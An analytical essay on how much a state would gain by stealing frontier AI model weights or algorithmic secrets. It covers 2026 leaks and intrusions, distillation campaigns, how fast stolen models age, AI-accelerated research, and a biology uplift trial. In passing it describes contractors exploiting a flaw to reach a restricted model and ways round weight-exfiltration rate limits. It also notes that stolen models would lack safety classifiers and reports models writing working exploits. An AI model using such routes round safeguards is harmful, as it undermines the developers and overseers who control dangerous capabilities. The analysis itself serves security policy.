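Some of the missing pieces have leaked separately. In March 2026, a packaging error made public about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming agents, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In September, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during a security test, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). An intruder with the same access might take the code for running a model along with its weights.

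### No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights

By 5 December 2026, no leading developer or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of a current closed model. News stories about "model theft" usually concern distillation. For example, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of using American models' answers to extract the models' abilities.

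In the best-known intrusion of 2026, outsiders gained the use of a model but did not take its weights. In April, Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using it since its release, and quoted a security executive, David Lindner, who thought a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Anthropic later described what appears to be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an access key, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

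Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do this because the model was still running on computers it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have switched off the copy.

The contractors did not try to steal model weights, but a government's hackers might well succeed. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for the protection of model weights. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a company at level 3 can keep out criminals but not skilled hackers who work for a state. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems when it made the assessments. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had conceded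 much the same point in its own risk report in August, where it said that the most sophisticated state attackers were outside the scope of its protections and that no other leading developer could stop them either.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and let fewer employees see sensitive material. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such measures could slow the development of new models.

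Some of Anthropic's existing controls should make a theft easier to notice. Two people have to approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. It hasn't published the limit, but at 100 megabits a second, copying a file the size of K3's would take about 35 hours. Security staff might spot a transfer that long, unless the thief split it up or found a way around the limit.

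The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had a stolen copy would have good reason to keep quiet. Fuchs handed over his description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and did not confess until January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested its copy.

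## What stolen weights do not teach: building the next model

A government that stole a model could run it for as long as it had the chips, but the developer would meanwhile be training a better one. To build a successor, the government would need knowledge that is mostly in the developer's training code, internal documents and researchers' heads rather than in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They argue that stealing these insights could help a thief build one model after another, instead of only using the one it stole.

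Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. A thief who stole RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used the method to make every later language model much more helpful.

That assumes the thief was already training language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to a group without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Such a group could still sell the recipe to someone who has them. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the difficulty δ is much higher for a recipe than for a finished model.

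### What the file reveals

RAND's report divides insights into three kinds and notes that weights can reveal some of them. Judging by published models, a thief could expect to learn roughly this much from the file:

| Kind of insight | Examples | What the weights probably reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and training | Architecture, cleaning of data, deciding how big a model to train | Much of the architecture, but little about the data or how the training run went |
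| Post-training | RLHF, practice on tasks that a computer can score | The resulting behaviour, but not the tasks or the scoring |
| Inference and deployment | Compressing the weights, faster kernels, agent harnesses | How the developer stored the numbers, but not the software around them |

An engineer can count the sub-networks in Kimi K3 but can't tell from the weights why Moonshot chose that number or which other designs it tried. RAND's researchers treated knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight, but a weights file contains only the design the developer kept.

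The knowledge that stolen weights leave out is expensive to recreate. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that can study everything their rivals publish, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. This suggests that copying a finished design does not remove the need to experiment.

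But weights can also be trained further, as Moonshot did to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of types of task at once, and reworked its training software so that the extra compute kept improving the model.

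A thief might improve a stolen model in the same way without paying to train the base model. American companies already do something like this legally. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open-weight models. The thief would still need the tasks, the scoring software and the compute, and would eventually need a new base model.

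### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model falls behind for two reasons, because developers find methods that need less compute and because they also use more of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates of both trends. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. After m months, a developer could therefore match the stolen model with

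2^(−m/8)

of the compute it originally took, or one-eighth after two years.

Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold gain each year. The compute used to train leading models has also grown about fivefold a year, and together these give a fifteenfold yearly gain in what researchers call effective compute. Six months after a theft, the newest models would be almost four times ahead by this measure. The eight-month halving rate covers models only up to 2023, so it may no longer hold.

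Open-weight models give more recent evidence, because their published weights stay fixed, as a stolen copy's would. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major release and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index of ability. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and the weights had not changed.

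Raschka's figures also show how long a thief might have had a better model than those free to download. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released 148 days later, beat its score on the index. A thief who copied Fable 5 on its first day would therefore have had an advantage over users of open-weight models for less than five months. Someone who stole a model before its release would have had longer.

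Other estimates of the gap are mostly larger. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks, comparing those with public questions to those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

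| Estimate | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | General index | 3 |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | General index | 6 |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

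All of these estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders had the ability that open-weight models have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will take to reach the leaders' current level. A thief who copied the newest model would close the backward-looking gap in a day. The forward-looking gap depends on what the thief's own researchers can do, so the theft would change it only as far as they could learn from the model or use it in their work.

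The developer would also keep learning from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A government running a stolen model in secret would have far fewer users to learn from.

### What a thief could do in a few months

A few months may be enough to do lasting harm. A spy agency could use a good model to break into many networks at once and stay in them, and it would still have the documents it stole after its hacking tools were out of date.

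Free models are a poorer substitute in hacking too. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with K3, which came out ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. But Amodei's estimate has held up fairly well. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

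Some of that gap is deliberate. Maier reports that Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and reduced this ability before publishing the weights. A stolen internal model might have no such limits.

Even a model that trails the best can be dangerous. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and in that interval an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for the Firefox web browser. It produced working exploits for six releases for about $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

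Armed forces also use models that are not the best. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. An older model may be good enough for an army that wants to translate documents or sort intelligence reports.

This is a strong argument that a short-lived lead can do harm, but a weaker one that the advantage would last. The targets of hacking can use newer models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. To keep its lead, the thief would have to turn a few months of access into something that lasts longer, such as a hidden presence in foreign networks, a weapon design or, possibly, AI research done by the model.

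### Judgment about what to try next

AI researchers constantly decide which data to use, which experiments to run and which results to believe. Much of the knowledge behind these decisions is tacit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2016 about the "taste" that doctoral students pick up from their advisers. A student proposes a problem and the adviser's face lights up or falls. The adviser has already weighed the problem's importance, difficulty and history, but might struggle to write down how.

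Taste seems to improve with experience. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, says that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste than the advanced students. It is harder to say whether the best researchers at the leading company also have much better taste than those at its closest rival, and that comparison matters more for a theft.

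Researchers who are better at judging which experiments to run need less compute. Suppose that 30% of an experienced team's large experiments succeed, compared with 10% of a less experienced team's. To get three successes, the experienced team needs about 10 experiments and the less experienced team needs about 30, which takes three times the compute. Stolen weights would not help the less experienced team choose its next experiment.

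Some insights, however, are easy to pass on. Experts at RAND's workshop thought someone could give away an invention like the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a phone call or at a party, because the idea is so compact. The 20 experts, who all worked in security or AI, as a group rated human spying and weaknesses among staff as promising routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. But a spy who passed on one breakthrough might still need years beside the inventor to learn how to find the next.

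Hiring is the more obvious way to get judgment, and it now seems to favour the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People move from leading companies to smaller ones, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral, but they also move from smaller companies to leading ones.

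A government could instead recruit someone to steal. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Bringing such a person back to work for the government that recruited them can be difficult. Two Soviet atomic spies, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, eventually moved to the USSR, but the authorities did not fully trust them, which limited their usefulness.

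### Secrets, chips and uranium

How much a thief gains from stolen ideas also depends on what limits AI progress. If developers can reach much more capable systems by making today's models larger, a thief mainly needs chips and gains little from a clever algorithm. Stolen engineering details, such as how to keep a training run going across many thousands of chips, would still help. If progress depends on a few new ideas, a short description of one could be as valuable as Fuchs's diagram.

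The history of the atomic bomb suggests that secrecy and control of materials work best together. After the war, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union made it slow and costly to separate enough uranium-235 for a simple bomb, but it was good enough for making plutonium. Stolen plans for a plutonium bomb made that route much safer, which weakened the attempt to control the ore. Stolen algorithms could weaken controls on chips in the same way, because better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it has.

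Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays arguing that AI companies should protect their algorithmic secrets as carefully as their weights. He reasoned that the models of 2024 would soon be obsolete, but that the companies were already working out the methods for far more capable ones, and that thousands of people had access to those methods. Stealing them, he argued, could be worth as much to China as ten times more compute.

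Whether this figure is realistic depends on how far ahead the secrets are. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms save a factor of about 3.2 in compute each year, close to the rate RAND cites. If a theft gives someone methods they would otherwise have had to wait m months for, the saving is

10^(m/24)

which is tenfold for methods two years ahead, 3.2-fold for one year and only about 1.5-fold for four months.

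Rivals often work out a new method in less than two years. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several other companies had their own within months. Some of these took several times less compute to train. Epoch AI also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases everyone knew that the method worked, as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima.

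A method that nobody outside the company has heard of might stay secret for longer, and a thief could take dozens of small improvements at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights are valuable for only weeks and others for years. Aschenbrenner was probably right that companies gave too little attention to their secrets, but to get a tenfold saving, a thief would need methods well ahead of what rivals were about to discover.

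### Distillation and what the copier brings to it

Distillation is a useful test of absorptive capacity because different companies can ask the same model the same questions and train their own models on its answers.

DeepSeek ran something like a test when it used its reasoning model R1 to teach smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

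| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student got 91% of its teacher's score in mathematics and the smallest got 36%. On GPQA, the smallest scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Small models would have scored lower with any training, so the table doesn't separate what each one learned from what it could already do. It does show that training a weak model on good answers is not enough to make it strong.

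A company that distils another company's model needs a capable model of its own and must know how to use the answers in training. The answers are a small part of the training text. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, whereas DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Just Security notes that the benefit probably depends on how well a company can fit the answers into its own training process. For example, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, which helps only a company that already has a reinforcement learning system.

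Open-weight models have lowered this barrier. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A university could do this because Alibaba had already paid to develop the base model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

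A thief with stolen weights could distil a model far more freely than a customer could. Nobody could close the thief's account, and the thief could read the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the chosen token alone. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. If the eight-chip machine that Runpod rents out for K3 handled 16 conversations at once, at 100 tokens a second each, it would generate that many in 29 days, for about $50,000. Stolen weights could therefore help a capable company train a successor, although the successor would mostly learn what the stolen model could already do.

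### The American accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and one reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns.

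In September, the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the value of the data. DeepSeek had said in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

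The advisory names many models but gives little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its details are puzzling. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the advisory gives.

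The claim about Moonshot is more informative. According to the advisory, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and K3 was out by 18 July, less than six weeks later. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a large training run, so Moonshot must have had most of K3 ready before it could query Fable 5. If the agencies are right, distillation helped finish a very large model that Moonshot could already build.

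When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. The Chinese embassy had earlier called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

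The defence has some merit, because developers everywhere use distillation and it is not illegal in itself. American companies also trained their models on internet text, often without permission, and Just Security takes this objection seriously. But using thousands of false accounts to get around a ban is hard to describe as standard research practice.

### How much of the narrowed gap distillation explains

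An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology policy, testified to Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers.

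Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks distillation might make a company's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use, and a developer can withhold its best model from the public.

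A rough calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a company that is behind by a factor of g trails by

12 × ln(g) ÷ ln(15)

months. With a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good methods, it would be about ten months behind. If distillation made its compute go four times as far, g would fall to 2.5 and the lag to about four months, which is the average that Epoch AI measured.

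This result fits the American official's explanation and the Chinese developers' equally well, because better engineering that saved the same amount of compute would produce the same lag. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and on private benchmarks open-weight models trail by 8 to 10 months, about what the formula gives for a company with no such help. Part of the narrowed gap may therefore exist only on tests whose questions developers have already seen.

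## Whether a stolen model can supply missing expertise

A stolen AI model might give a thief short of skilled staff some of the missing skill, because leading models can write software, run experiments and advise people in a laboratory. It might help engineers copy it, which a captured B-29 could not do for Tupolev's team. It might also answer questions of the kind that Khariton could not put to Fuchs's papers.

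### How a model could help its thief

The model would start by writing any missing inference code and tuning it for the thief's chips. It would then suggest and test techniques to help the thief's researchers work out methods that the model's developer had kept secret. The researchers and the model would use those methods to build a successor. This work would also raise the thief's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use whatever it stole next.

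A stolen model could most plausibly help with adapting to new chips, since Kimi K3 has already sped up its own kernels. But the stolen model can't help until it is running, so the thief would probably start with a free open-weight model, which could do much of the same work.

Recovering secret methods is harder. A model can't remember how its developer trained it, so it would have to find the methods by experiment, as any research team would. A thief who rediscovered only one or two methods might also miss much of their combined benefit. Willison (2026) quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", techniques that get more out of the same chips. Each new one reportedly increases the benefit of earlier ones.

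How much the thief gains depends on whether the model multiplies the work of its researchers or replaces researchers it doesn't have. In the earlier example of absorptive capacity, 50 units of leaked knowledge were available, and a firm absorbed a share x / (x + 20) of them, where x was its own research. These are the units absorbed if a model triples a firm's research, and if it instead does 20 units of research by itself:

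| Firm's own research | Without the model | Model triples the research | Model adds 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.4 | 6.5 | 25.6 |
| 30 units | 30 | 40.9 | 35.7 |

A model that serves as a very good assistant, tripling research output, still leaves a weak firm weak. The firm can nearly catch up only if the model can do research by itself.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known description of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) explains the scenario's assumptions about theft.

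In the scenario, China's AI developers are about six months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model. Without the theft, OpenBrain's lead would grow, because Agent-2 speeds up AI research. OpenBrain can use it to build the next model sooner, then use that model to build another. The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps OpenBrain tighten its security, which takes about a year.

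Dean treats weights and secret methods as separate targets. He estimated that the weights took up about 2 terabytes, but that the most valuable tenth of a month's research insights would fit in one kilobyte, or a couple of paragraphs of text. About 1,000 employees had broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. By these figures, the methods are far easier to steal than the weights. In the scenario, China still wants the weights because Agent-2 can do research itself.

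Dean based some of his forecasts on anonymous polls at AI security workshops and called many of the forecasts highly uncertain. He expected leading American companies to reach roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale in 2026, which has held up well so far. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at about that level. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai were still releasing their own models that autumn.

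### How much research models did in 2026

Models now do most of the programming at some leading developers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

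Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of making a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. The agents still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

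Most of these figures measure activity, and workers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median member of Anthropic's research teams estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers at various organisations that spring. They typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, partly because AI makes it easy to do extra work that matters less. Even the value estimates may be too high, since people in a METR experiment in early 2025 overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

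The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

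METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. However, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Counting the growth in experiment compute separately cuts AI's share to less than half.

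Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, the company believes some of its secrets are useful to rivals even as a few written facts.

Developers also seem to differ in how much their models speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Google reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither of the company's two warning levels for AI research. A thief's gain would therefore depend on whose model it stole and how well its researchers could work with that model.

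### Experiments still need chips

A model can suggest a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but the thief needs chips to run them. Tadepalli uses a simple formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to show how the two combine:

speed of progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Suppose that a model multiplies labour by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and that the thief has a tenth of the developer's compute but equally good researchers. With the developer's speed before AI as 1, the formula gives:

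| | Labour | Compute | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer without the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer with the model | 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Thief without the model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Thief with the model | 4 | 0.1 | 0.76 |

The stolen model doubles the thief's speed, but the thief is still slower than the developer was before AI. The developer would progress about six times as fast as the thief without the theft, and 2.8 times as fast with it. The thief has a tenth of the developer's compute and would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up for it, but the developer has the same model.

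This example probably exaggerates the benefit. The thief could otherwise use an open-weight model that is only a few months behind, so its labour would not start at 1. Running the model also takes chips away from experiments. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day in August, at the prices customers pay. If a thief's 1,000 researchers each used that much, the total would be more than $600,000 a day.

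The exponents are assumptions, and a different pair would change the numbers. But METR (2026) published a guess in July that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, and Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure if compute stays fixed.

### Choosing what to work on

Models are much better at raising a score than at deciding what to study. In one project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

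Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a task without a score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with a different company's model, it failed in much the same ways.

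The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and developers have released better models since. Still, a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents took five papers from the first question to the final draft without research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

Anthropic has some evidence that this judgment is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, shown how the work turned out, rated the suggestions of the best November 2025 model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows progress but doesn't show that Claude has better judgment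 than Anthropic's researchers.

A thief may need less of this judgment than the developer did. To catch up, it can have its agents try to build a model that matches the stolen model's scores, which is the kind of task they are good at. It also knows that this goal can be reached. But getting ahead requires choosing goals that nobody has reached, so a thief that relied on the stolen model for ideas would probably get stuck near where the developer was at the time of the theft.

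Meanwhile, the developer would be using a newer model for its own research, with the people who built it available to help. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, a stolen copy would become outdated in about half the time.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Building a weapon also takes practical skill, which a model can only describe. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such descriptions help. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They worked alone, and the staff gave them goals but no instructions.

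The researchers randomly chose 77 of the participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

This result is weaker evidence against AI help than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it.

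The other results mostly favour AI, but not by much. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI took about six days less. The AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked more often than the group without AI. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

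Manual skill was not always the main obstacle. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded. The models were least useful in a task that depended on choosing the right materials, because they often gave wrong answers and beginners couldn't tell. This was largely a failure of explicit rather than tacit knowledge. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some techniques best by watching.

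### Later models and more experienced users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic says that in the spring of 2025 its models could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later, tasks that take 12 hours. Laboratory work is different, but a better model should at least make fewer mistakes about materials. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find a larger benefit, though the YouTube result suggests that better answers alone would not remove every obstacle.

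Anthropic's own assessments also suggest a larger benefit. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic also runs exercises to test what experts can do with its models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one in which 32 participants had 16 hours to plan a difficult scientific project with Mythos 5.2. Of these, 27 said they could not have done it in that time without the model, and graders thought that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days. But no plan in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data,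 but it was often wrong about which technical details mattered.

That exercise doesn't contradict the trial, because nobody in the exercise had to carry out a plan. It suggests that experts get more from a model than beginners do, partly because they can recognise a bad answer.

### Reading stolen weapons documents with a model

A model could speed up much of the paperwork in the earlier cases. Khariton's team redid every calculation behind Fuchs's sketches, and a capable model could check many of them in days. It could also translate and index 10,000 stolen pages, look for contradictions that might reveal planted information, and explain written knowledge from fields in which the team lacked expertise, such as metallurgy. The thief could use a free model for all of this. But a stolen copy could come without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that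 Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Facts that nobody wrote down are harder for a model to supply. The builders of the first TEA lasers didn't realise that the inductance of a transformer mattered, so a model trained on all their papers would not have learned this from them. It might still have suggested checking the transformer when a laser failed. A model could be most useful as an adviser to engineers who can describe a fault, then try its suggestions and judge them. Khariton's team had such engineers, but Libya apparently had hardly anyone able to use the equipment it bought, so it would have gained much less.

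A developer could also train a model on recordings like the Shenzhen laboratory's films of graduates taking lithography parts apart. These recordings show what people do with their hands, but not necessarily why, and they can't reveal a cause that nobody in the room has noticed.

A stolen model would not produce plutonium, even if its advice were perfect. Like Fuchs's documents, a model that shortens the design work can bring the first test forward, but no earlier than the date when enough fissile material is available.
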